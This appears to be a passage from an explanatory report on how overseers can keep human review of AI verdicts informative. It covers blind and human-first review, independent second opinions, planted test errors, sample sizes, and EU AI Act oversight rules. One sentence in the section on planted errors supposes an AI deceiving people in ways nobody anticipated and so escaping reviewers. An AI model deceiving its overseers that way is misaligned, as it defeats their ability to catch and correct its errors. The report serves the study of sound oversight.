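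Accuracy may not reveal such placeholders. On the form that Fogliato and colleagues used, every finding was set to "no" until the radiologist changed it. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who left the whole form untouched would have been right 93% of the time, more often than the radiologists who did the work. The radiologists clearly did look, since they identified more than 80% of the findings that were present. But an overseer who tracked only overall accuracy couldn't have told whether they had.

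Reviewers need a reason to make the first report accurate. The overseer can score it separately, leave the form blank instead of filling in a default, and lock the answer once the AI's verdict appears. The overseer can also make the first report final in a random share of cases. In the running example, looking raises the accuracy of the first report from 50% to 70%. If that report is final in one case in ten, looking is worth an average of 2 percentage points to the reviewer, which may not be enough to justify the effort. If every first report is scored, looking is worth the full 20 points.

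Reviewers may also dislike the arrangement. The human-first radiologists said the AI had been useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. Asked whether it made them faster, they gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2, although the two groups took about equally long. They also wanted a colleague's opinion on only 6% of the findings that they had marked and the AI had not, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. An overseer who has both answers can refer these disagreements automatically, without relying on the reviewer's doubts.

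### Keeping the first report

Many forms have room for only one answer, so the reviewer's revision replaces the first report. In the running example, a rational reviewer who then sees the AI's verdict will revise every conflicting report to match it. The overseer ends up with the same file as in AI-first review, though the process takes an extra step.

| What the file contains, for 1,000 cases | Accuracy of the final label | Visible disagreements | AI errors among them |
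|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first report | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Human-first, revised report only | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Human-first, first and revised reports | 90% | 340 | 70 |

Keeping the revised report too helps to sort the disagreements. In the bell-curve example, where the reviewer's impressions vary in strength, the first reports conflict with the AI's verdict in 3,400 of 10,000 cases. After seeing the verdict, the reviewer stands by 98 of these reports and withdraws the rest. The AI is wrong in 59% of the 98 cases and 19% of the others. An adjudicator with little time should start with the 98, but checking only those would miss 642 of the 700 AI errors among the conflicts. If real reviewers stand by their reports out of pride rather than because they have strong evidence, the AI's error rates in the two groups will differ less.

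Revised reports can also give a false impression of consensus. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters diagnosed 100 eye cases before and after seeing the response of AMIE, a diagnostic AI. The raters' initial accuracy was 84%, and AMIE's was 83%. After seeing AMIE's response, the raters ranked the correct diagnosis higher, and the share of cases on which they agreed about the leading diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. Because the extra agreement came after everyone had read the same response, only the raters' first answers show how far they independently supported a diagnosis.

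Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level before the AI panel opens. The accountant then checks the AI's output against its sources, writes down where their own reasoning differs and signs a final conclusion. The first estimate stays in the file as a separate entry. The team has not tested the procedure on accountants, and warns that people may complete the checks as a formality or become more attached to a mistaken first estimate.

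### Paige Prostate

Some medical software already follows the human-first order. Paige Prostate helps pathologists look for cancer in scanned slides of prostate biopsies. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, authorised it as a supplement to the pathologist's own review. The pathologist examines the slide first. If the software detects suspicious tissue, it then marks the one spot most likely to contain cancer, so the pathologist can look again if they missed it. The product's entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *Paige Prostate*, describes the same sequence.

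In the study the FDA evaluated, 16 pathologists assessed 527 slides (171 with cancer) both with and without the software. Their detection of cancer on individual slides improved by 7.3% on average with the software, and their reading of benign slides was unaffected. The study compared assistance with no assistance, so it doesn't show whether the human-first order contributed to the improvement.

The software can prompt a pathologist to reconsider a slide they thought was benign, but it doesn't mark slides "benign". A missing mark can still discourage a suspicion of cancer, because the pathologist knows the software found nothing suspicious. Neither the FDA's announcement nor the database entry mentions a step in which the pathologist records a diagnosis before the mark appears. A laboratory that stores only the final diagnosis can't tell whether the pathologist found the cancer unaided or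 reconsidered the slide because of the mark.

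## Can the two judgements be collected without either seeing the other?

Human-first review keeps the AI's verdict from influencing the reviewer's first report, but the reviewer may still revise that report after seeing the verdict, and an AI that receives the report may copy it. An overseer can prevent both by having the AI and the reviewer judge each case separately and comparing their answers only once both are final. This is easy to arrange, but deciding what to do when the answers differ is harder.

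### A second person settles disagreements

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that the AI and a reviewer each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ. At least one person always supports the final answer, which helps where the law or the public demands human approval.

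Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways. The AI and the first reviewer may both be right, which has probability ha. The first reviewer may be right and the AI wrong, with the second person siding with the reviewer, which has probability h(1 − a)h. Or the first reviewer may be wrong and the AI right, with the second person siding with the AI, which has probability (1 − h)ah. These add up to

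h² + 2h(1 − h)a.

In the running example this is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9, or 86.8%, which is lower than the AI's 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, the second person judges the 340 disputed ones. When they side with the reviewer, they correct 49 of the AI's errors but overturn 81 of its correct verdicts.

The design rejects the AI's verdict only when two people in a row reject it. Two readings that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 1.69 in log-odds, while the verdict has a weight of 2.20, so the AI is still more likely to be right. The design is more accurate than the AI only if the verdict weighs less than two readings, which means that a must be below

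h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit on the AI's accuracy is 84.5%. The limit is the same for Lu and colleagues' crowd because it also takes two contrary readings in a row to overturn a verdict there. If the AI were right 90% of the time, both people would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Telling the second person which answer came from the AI would raise accuracy to 90%, because a rational second person would side with the AI in every dispute. But the 340 extra readings would then only reproduce the AI's verdicts.

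The design compares much better with a vote among people. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time, and the third votes only when the first two disagree. Their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time and takes 2,420 readings for 1,000 cases. The design is right 86.8% of the time and takes 1,340 readings.

### Ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice*, a later paper by mostly the same team, compares the design with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the decision. The researchers reused ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they formed every possible pair of answers from people who had worked without AI, then applied the rule to each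 pair together with the AI's answer.

The design was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The design required more human work, because each case where the AI and the first person disagreed needed a second person. The share of such cases ranged from 22% in the book review dataset to 49% in the fake hotel review dataset.

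When the AI was wrong, however, the design was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the design was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice. An overseer who mainly wants reviewers to catch the AI's errors should give the loss at least as much attention as the gain. By these averages, the design's advantage over AI advice disappears if leaving an AI error in place does about three times as much harm as overturning a correct verdict.

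Both results come from how people handled disagreements. When the AI was right and someone had initially disagreed, people with AI advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In the design, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people with advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of such cases.

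The formula accounts for part of this. If people are right 70% of the time, a wrong verdict has only a 49% chance of being rejected twice, while a correct one has a 91% chance of surviving. But the formula assumes that the second person is equally accurate whether or not the AI is right. In the data, their accuracy fell from 71% when the AI was right to 47% when it was wrong, even though the first person had caught the error, probably because the cases that misled the AI also misled people.

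If the reviewer in the running example saw the AI's advice and switched as often as these people did, their accuracy would be 77.8%, nine points below the design's 86.8%. A reviewer who copied every AI verdict would be more accurate than either. The design therefore improves on people who keep their own view too often, but not on an AI that is much more accurate than they are.

People with AI advice can do worse than the design because they follow the advice too rarely or because they can't tell good advice from bad. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched the design just by following the AI more often. On the book reviews, both were right more than 80% of the time, and to match the design people would have needed to get much better at recognising the AI's errors.

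The results were similar when the AI explained its advice. In 16 further conditions with explanations, the design was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three, all from the fake hotel reviews. According to the formula, two people who are each right 51% of the time and an AI that is right 87% of the time together reach only about 70%.

One reason for caution is that nobody in these studies worked under the design. The researchers assembled the votes afterwards from people who didn't know a second person might follow them. A real second person would know that every case they saw was disputed, and might work more carefully or try to guess which answer was the AI's. In three of the ten datasets, people with AI advice had first recorded their own answer, so the comparison was partly with human-first review. Some of the AI systems were also old, such as ChatGPT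 3.5. Current systems probably have a larger lead over people on many of these tasks, which would make the AI alone harder to beat.

The design was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed for their earlier paper, including the one where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person. The design was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a vote among three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human readings. In five of the six datasets, people's answers agreed with one another more than with the AI's, beyond what their accuracy would explain, so two people who reject a verdict provide less evidence against it than the formula assumes.

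The choice of the second person makes a large difference. *Beyond AI advice* could rank people by their accuracy without AI in five datasets. When the second person came from the top third, the design beat AI advice by between 5.6 points (for the most accurate first reviewers) and 17 points (for the least accurate). When the second person came from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. An organisation with few experts should therefore save them for the disputes.

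### The same reports, used differently

Collecting the reports separately preserves information, but combining them by vote can still lose some of it. In the running example, the AI's verdict alone removes 0.531 bits of the overseer's uncertainty. Adding the reviewer's report raises this to 0.575 bits, and adding the second person's reports on the disputed cases raises it to 0.601. The final label from the vote removes only 0.437 bits, so an overseer who keeps only that label knows less than one who has only the AI's verdict.

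The table shows what other rules would do with the same verdicts and reports, for 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers.

| Rule | Unsafe answers passed | Safe answers held back |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Ask a second person who is right 70% of the time to settle disputes | 66 | 66 |
| Ask a specialist who is right 90% of the time to settle disputes | 32 | 32 |
| Hold back an answer if either the AI or the reviewer objects | 15 | 185 |

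The last rule makes the most errors, 200 in all. But if passing an unsafe answer is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, it does the least harm, slightly less than using the specialist, and it saves the specialist's time. The overseer can choose between these rules, or change the rule later, only if the file contains both original answers.

Berger and colleagues recommend adjusting the balance another way, by changing how suspicious an answer must look before the AI calls it unsafe. If the AI objects to everything, an objection from either person is enough to hold an answer back. Two people who are each right 70% of the time would then catch 91% of unsafe answers but also hold back 51% of safe ones. If the AI objects to nothing, both people must object, and the figures fall to 49% and 9%. Intermediate settings offer compromises that a human vote can't. In the six datasets, however,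 the AI alone offered better compromises than the design did.

A rule can also fail because nothing shows which answer is right. In the safety-related tasks that Shi and colleagues studied, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. To improve on Sonnet, software has to choose the human answer on more items from the first group than from the second. Confidence was a weak guide. When one correct and one wrong Sonnet answer were compared at random, Sonnet was more confident in the correct one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for people was 64%, with confidence measured by agreement among the three raters.

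Shi and colleagues also tried software that chose between the human and AI answers based on the content of the question. It recovered more of the human corrections than a method based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones. Both methods missed many of the same corrections on deception tasks, among the cases where an overseer would most want a human opinion.

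### Giving each case to one judge

Routing avoids disagreements by sending each case either to the AI or to a person. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases to send to each. They showed 1,501 people GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and measured how often people classified the statement correctly at each level of the estimate.

When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and to give people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of several policies from these data:

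| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

They then tested the four policies that involve people, along with one that gave people a simplified, three-level estimate. All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions, and the two routing policies were statistically indistinguishable. Hiding the AI's estimate from people therefore made almost no difference to the results once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about. Hiding it would also give an overseer independent reports on the uncertain cases. People could also see AI-selected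 evidence without a verdict, as some of Jain and colleagues' raters did.

Routing is good for accuracy, but it gives an overseer only one judgement per case, and without random checks no human sees the AI's confident errors.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that even an ideal combination of human and AI assessments would be barely more accurate than the best routing policy. But the human assessments came from people who had already seen the AI's estimate. Because they gave probabilities instead of labels, an analyst could probably recover much of their own evidence, but only assessments made without seeing the AI's estimate would show directly what separate reports could add.

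Better AI also leaves less for people to do. When Agarwal and colleagues redid their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, instead of GPT-4o, the best policy sent far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share. That policy was barely more accurate than the AI alone. This result applies to factual statements from Wikipedia.

### Different verdicts for different people

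When many people judge the same case, an overseer can weaken the AI's influence on all of them without hiding its verdicts. Lu and colleagues simulated two ways to do this. In their simulations, 60 people judge a story one after another, and each is right 70% of the time on their own.

The first is to show each person the verdict of a different AI. In the simulation, 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. When everyone saw the same verdict from an AI that was right 85% of the time, the group settled on the right answer 85% of the time and corrected 19% of the AI's errors. When each person saw a different AI's verdict, the group was right 99% of the time and corrected 99% of the errors. With AIs that were right only 60% of the time, using a different one for each person raised the group's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

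These results depend on the AIs making independent errors. With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between models from different companies, 60 models would provide only about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, so the remedy would be much weaker in practice.

Giving people different AI verdicts also doesn't necessarily bring more human evidence into the record. In the simulations, it helped more when people relied on the AI more. Someone who copies their AI's verdict passes on only that AI's evidence, which an overseer could get by running the models and counting their answers, without asking anyone to read the story.

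The second remedy is to call an expert when the group is slow to reach a consensus. Slowness is a warning sign because people who read the case for themselves are more likely to object to a wrong verdict. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and the first reviewer dissents from 30% of its correct verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones. An expert called after every dissent by the first reviewer would review 46% of cases, and the AI would be wrong in 61% of those.

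Expert review works only while people use their own readings. If the first person copies the AI, consensus forms at once and nobody calls the expert. In the mixed crowd with the 85% AI, the group was slow enough to trigger a review in only 13% of runs, and it still corrected only 31% of the AI's errors. An overseer who relies on slow consensus to trigger reviews would get the fewest when reviewers trust the AI most. A blind reading from even one person per case would be a more dependable trigger.

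### Showing the reviewer a peer's opinion

An overseer who has collected a blind human opinion might show it to the decision-maker to balance the AI's influence. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with online workers who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's answer, and some also saw the answer of a peer who had judged the same reviews without AI.

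People who saw a peer's opinion followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer and felt more confident about their correct answers. The effects were larger when the peers disagreed with the AI more often. In a second experiment with 516 people, it made no difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

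The researchers chose the peers by how often they agreed with the AI, not by their accuracy. One group agreed with it on only 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, these peers can't have been right on more than 55%, so many of their objections were mistaken. People are less willing to follow the AI when they see a peer disagree with it, but they still don't know whether the AI is wrong in that case.

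In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a peer's opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong AI answers less often without rejecting more correct ones, but only if the peers mostly agreed with the AI. The researchers compared them with similar participants, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the full randomised groups, because people who ask for help may still differ from people who don't. The full groups showed much the same trade-off as in the first two experiments.

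The peer's original answer is more useful to an overseer than its effect on someone else. The peer judged the review without seeing the AI's answer, so the overseer can compare the two answers directly.

### Fingerprints

Forensic laboratories faced the problem of dependent second opinions long before current AI systems existed. When an examiner concludes that a crime-scene print came from a particular person, a second examiner usually verifies the identification. The second examiner knows the first one's conclusion in ordinary verification but not in blind verification.

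*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, examines a mistaken fingerprint identification. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, a computer search for a print found on a bag of detonators listed Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, among the closest candidates. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two colleagues agreed. Spanish police later matched the print to another man. Of the three FBI examiners, only the first had reached a conclusion without knowing what a colleague thought.

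Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, measured how much independent examination could help. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have exposed every false match. It would also have exposed most of the wrong exclusions.

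Blind verification suits this task better than the running example. The second examiner is about as accurate as the first, so a disagreement is a strong reason to look again. False matches also seem to come mostly from individual mistakes rather than from prints that mislead everyone. But the examiners in the study knew they were taking part in research and weren't working on a famous case. The study therefore doesn't show how often pressure or a shared expectation leads several examiners to the same false match.

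Hiding the first conclusion is not always enough to make a verification blind. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer the first conclusion from being asked, so the laboratory has to mix in comparisons that reached other conclusions. Similarly, reviewers who receive only answers the AI marked "unsafe" know its verdict even if the screen doesn't show it. A second person who sees only disputed cases is in a better position, because they know only that the AI and the first reviewer disagree, not which of them said "unsafe".

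### Mammograms

Berger and colleagues note that European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI could replace one of the two radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then count the cancers each combination of readers would have found.

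| Readers whose flags count | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI only | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI's flags led to almost as many cancers as those of two radiologists, but they were not all the same cancers. The AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had passed, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had passed. The radiologist in the third row caught 15 of those 23. An overseer who looked only at the totals for the AI and the two radiologists might have concluded that people had nothing to add. (The count can't include cancers that all three missed.)

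The rule for handling disagreements matters as much here as the separate readings. One flag is enough to start a discussion, so two readers who see nothing can't outvote a third who does. This is practical because radiologists flag only a small share of healthy women. With hazards this rare, most discussions started by the reviewer in the running example would be about false alarms.

The radiologists in the discussion could see what the earlier readers had flagged, and a confident AI mark may well have influenced them. If the clinic keeps the original readings, it can still check how often that influence led the group to dismiss a radiologist's correct suspicion.

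## How can an overseer check that reviews still carry information?

Most review systems log how often people override the AI. If reviewers changed 1% of verdicts, a manager might conclude either that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading the cases. The table shows three organisations, each with 10,000 cases and an override rate of about 1%. The second employs the reviewer from the bell-curve example, who overrules the AI only on very strong evidence.

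| What is happening | Verdicts overridden | AI errors corrected | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right 99% of the time, and the reviewer catches every error | 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| The AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer nearly always defers | 98 | 58 of 1,000 | 982 |
| The AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer doesn't look but hits the wrong button in 1% of cases | 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 1,080 |

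The agreement rate doesn't help either, because it is just 100% minus the override rate. All three organisations would report 99% agreement, and an overseer who treated that as independent confirmation would be badly overconfident in the last two.

### Comparing correction rates

The correction rate is 100% in the first organisation, 5.8% in the second and 1% in the third, so it does distinguish them. But a low rate can mean either that reviewers defer to the AI's verdict or that they can't recognise its errors even without seeing the verdict. To find out which, the overseer needs reviewers to judge similar cases without seeing the verdict. If they correct 70% of the AI's errors that way and 6% when they see the verdict first, seeing it is keeping them from correcting errors they could catch on their own. If they correct 20% either way, hiding the verdict won't help, and they probably need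 training or better tools.

A cascade, anchoring and reduced effort would all lower the correction rate when reviewers see the verdict first, so a lower rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

The overseer also has to count how many correct verdicts the reviewer overturns, since someone who objects to everything has a correction rate of 100%. Objections carry no information if they are equally common for right and wrong verdicts, as they are for the careless button-presser (1% of each) and the reviewer who shares the AI's blind spots (25% of each). The bell-curve reviewer rarely objects, but does so to 5.8% of wrong verdicts and only 0.44% of right ones, so each objection multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 13. (If the AI is more accurate on one kind of case, the overseer should make this comparison separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.)

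These checks require someone to establish which verdicts were wrong. One easy mistake is to adjudicate only the disputes. With only two labels, the reviewer is right in every dispute where the AI is wrong, so the correction rate would be 100% however many errors the reviewer had missed. The adjudicator also has to check cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

An adjudicator who sees the AI's verdict could be influenced by it, just as the reviewer is. Lijo's proposal for measuring the time that AI saves includes an independent, blind audit of finished work done with and without AI. An overseer comparing blind and verdict-first reviews could do the same. It also helps to score both groups against the same AI answers, as Shi and colleagues did, because an update to the AI could make its errors easier or harder to spot.

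### Hiding the verdict at random

An overseer can collect blind readings during ordinary work by withholding the AI's verdict on a small random share of cases, perhaps one in 20. The AI still stores a verdict for every case, and the software decides at random whether to show it when a reviewer opens the case. Because the choice is random, the withheld cases are on average as difficult as the others, whereas managers or reviewers might pick easy ones.

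The overseer can first compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI when its verdict is withheld and when it is visible, which doesn't require an adjudicator. In the running example, the reviewer disagrees on 34% of cases when the verdict is withheld, but never when it is visible. The overseer would therefore expect about 17 disagreements in 50 withheld cases and none in 50 ordinary ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. It shows that seeing the verdict changes what reviewers report, but not that the lost objections were useful. With the reviewer who shares the AI's blind spots, disagreement would fall from 25% to zero and the overseer would have lost nothing.

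Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, analysed a related idea for people who choose one after another. Some of them, the "guinea pigs" of the paper's subtitle, must choose early, before they can observe others. Their choices then depend on their own information, so everyone later can learn from them. Sgroi evaluated this strategy for a social planner and for a firm whose product may or may not be worth buying.

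In the classic cascade model, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. When each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, the group settles on the right option about 75% of the time. If the first 11 people instead choose without seeing each other's choices, their majority is right 92% of the time, and so is everyone who follows it. The first 11 do slightly worse because they can't learn from one another. Each is right 70% of the time instead of at most 75%, which adds about half a mistake across all 11.

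In AI-assisted review, hiding the verdict does more harm per case because the verdict is so accurate. If the reviewer's report is the final label, hiding the verdict on 500 of 10,000 cases raises the errors in those cases from 50 to 150. The overseer can avoid the extra errors by using the stored verdict as the provisional label and treating the blind report as a measurement. An adjudicator could then settle the disagreements, so the check would take only the reviewer's and the adjudicator's time.

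Reviewers can see when a verdict is missing, and may read those cases more carefully. The blind readings would then show what reviewers can do on their own, but not how closely they read the other 95% of cases.

### How many cases it takes

Measuring a correction rate takes many more cases than detecting a gap in disagreement, because only the AI's errors count. The usual formula for the number of errors needed is

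n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected correction rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a correction rate of 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is to find out whether its reviewers could catch its mistakes. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time makes 81 errors in about 810 cases, but one that is wrong 1% of the time makes that many in about 8,100. Someone has to establish the right answer to all 8,100 cases to find the errors. If the overseer withholds only one verdict in 20, it takes 162,000 cases to collect 8,100 blind readings.

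Comparing two correction rates can take even more errors. An overseer would need roughly 120 AI errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 21%, which is about the size of the falls that Shi and colleagues measured. A near-total cascade takes far fewer errors to detect. If reviewers who see the verdict correct none of 30 AI errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that their correction rate is below 10%.

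These numbers hold only if each error is an independent test. If the AI makes the same mistake about one chemical mixture 40 times, the overseer learns mostly how reviewers handle that mistake. A sample from one unusually careful reviewer is similarly misleading about the rest of the team.

In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. An organisation that wants to stop reviewing would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to establish that with 95% confidence. An AI with an error rate only just below 0.85% would have a 5% chance of passing this audit. To pass half the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.2%.

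### Planting known errors

Because real AI errors are rare, overseers can plant some. The overseer takes cases with a known answer, attaches a wrong verdict to some of them and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work. If the AI usually gives reasons for its verdicts, the planted verdicts need reasons too, or they will stand out. Planting 81 wrong verdicts provides as many errors as the overseer would otherwise need 8,100 cases to collect. After the reviewer finishes, the software must restore the right answer so that a dangerous reply with a planted "safe" verdict never reaches anyone.

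In the most useful version, half of the reviewers see a case with the wrong verdict and the other half, a blind group, see the same case with no verdict. Any difference in accuracy beyond chance must then come from the verdict. The overseer should also include known-answer cases where the verdict is right, to measure how often reviewers overturn correct verdicts.

Planted errors are much less reliable as a measure of how many real errors reviewers would catch. The easiest way to plant an error is to reverse the verdict on a case the AI got right, but people also find those cases easier. In data collected by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right on about 76% of the items that Sonnet answered correctly and 37% of those it got wrong. An overseer who reversed Sonnet's correct answers could therefore expect independent readers to catch planted errors at about twice the rate of real ones.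 The AI's own past errors are more realistic tests, but an organisation only knows about the ones that somebody eventually noticed.

An overseer also can't use planted errors to test for errors they don't know how to recognise. If an AI deceived people in a way nobody had thought of, reviewers could catch every planted error and still miss the deception.

Reviewers may also learn to spot planted cases, which might have an old date, an unusual format or reasons that don't quite fit the verdict. A reviewer who recognised and corrected half of the planted cases this way, but copied the AI everywhere else, would have a measured correction rate of 50% while correcting none of the AI's real errors. How quickly reviewers learn this is unclear, and probably depends on how carefully the overseer prepares the planted cases. The overseer can check for the problem by comparing the correction rate on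 planted cases with the rate on real errors that come to light later.

Planted errors may change how people work even if nobody can recognise them as planted. In Lijo's example, a rational reviewer who expects an error rate of 1% would check each draft for about 50 seconds and catch 15% of errors. If the overseer announces that another 5% of drafts will contain planted errors, and missing one is as bad for the reviewer as missing a real one, the reviewer would check for almost ten minutes and catch 86%. If the planting continues, this improvement is real, but each draft takes about nine more minutes to review. If the overseer plants errors only during an announced audit, the audit will greatly overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch during the rest of the year.

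### Experts who saw the errors but kept their scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored every video blind. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and its reasons, rated how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own score.

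The team had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't say that some scores had been altered. The team later cut the 34 altered scores to 26, discarding 8 because the experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video.

The experts gave an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 to 44% of planted scores, compared with 10% of the scores the AI had got right. They caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They noticed undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

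Yet they revised their own scores about equally often when the AI's score was planted (21% of 312 ratings) and when it was right (17% of 960). This is not evidence of copying, because the experts had already recorded their own scores, and someone who rejects the AI's score has no reason to change their own.

In this study, reviewers' agreement ratings gave much better warnings of AI errors than their revisions did. At these rates, with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, a low agreement rating would raise the chance that the AI is wrong to about 33%, while a revision would raise it only to 12%. An overseer who logged only revisions would have missed most of what the experts had noticed. Asking reviewers directly whether they agree with the AI takes a few seconds.

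The 44% probably doesn't apply to AI-first review. These experts could compare the AI's score with one they had already written down, and the study had no group that saw the AI's score first. The screening also removed errors that the experts had little chance of catching. In one video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they worked blind, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

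The study also illustrates the problem with adjudicators who see the AI's answer. One researcher wrote the answer key after reading the AI's comments. When the experts saw the AI's scores, their average error fell by 0.14 points measured against that key, but by 0.05 to 0.10 points measured against four keys based only on the blind scores.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) also mentions less specific requirements in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa. The Act's rules cover "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended in 2026) requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee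 it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output.

Article 14 does not specify whether the reviewer or the AI should report first, and it sets no minimum correction rate. Awareness of automation bias also does little to stop a cascade, because a reviewer who fully understands the bias can still have good reason to copy every verdict of a more accurate AI.

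A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The two people who verify a match "separately" need not do so blind. Both know which match the system proposed, and the article doesn't prohibit the second from seeing the first one's conclusion, as the later examiners did in the Mayfield case. According to *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains the rule, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and it "could be sufficient" for the system to log their verifications automatically.

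A log of confirmations can look the same whether or not the reviewers checked independently. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches and 900 are right. Two independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would both confirm 441 of the correct matches and 9 of the wrong ones. The confirmed matches would be 98% accurate, but about half of the correct ones would be lost. Two reviewers who copied the system would confirm all 1,000, including the 100 errors. In either case, the log would show two confirmations for every match the organisation acted on.

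None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and remote identification. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

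One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A supplier that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the EU had published only one, on quality management. A draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. The draft has a section called "Testing for automation bias" and, for remote identification, one called "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The final version could make tests like those described here part of ordinary compliance, but the draft may still change.

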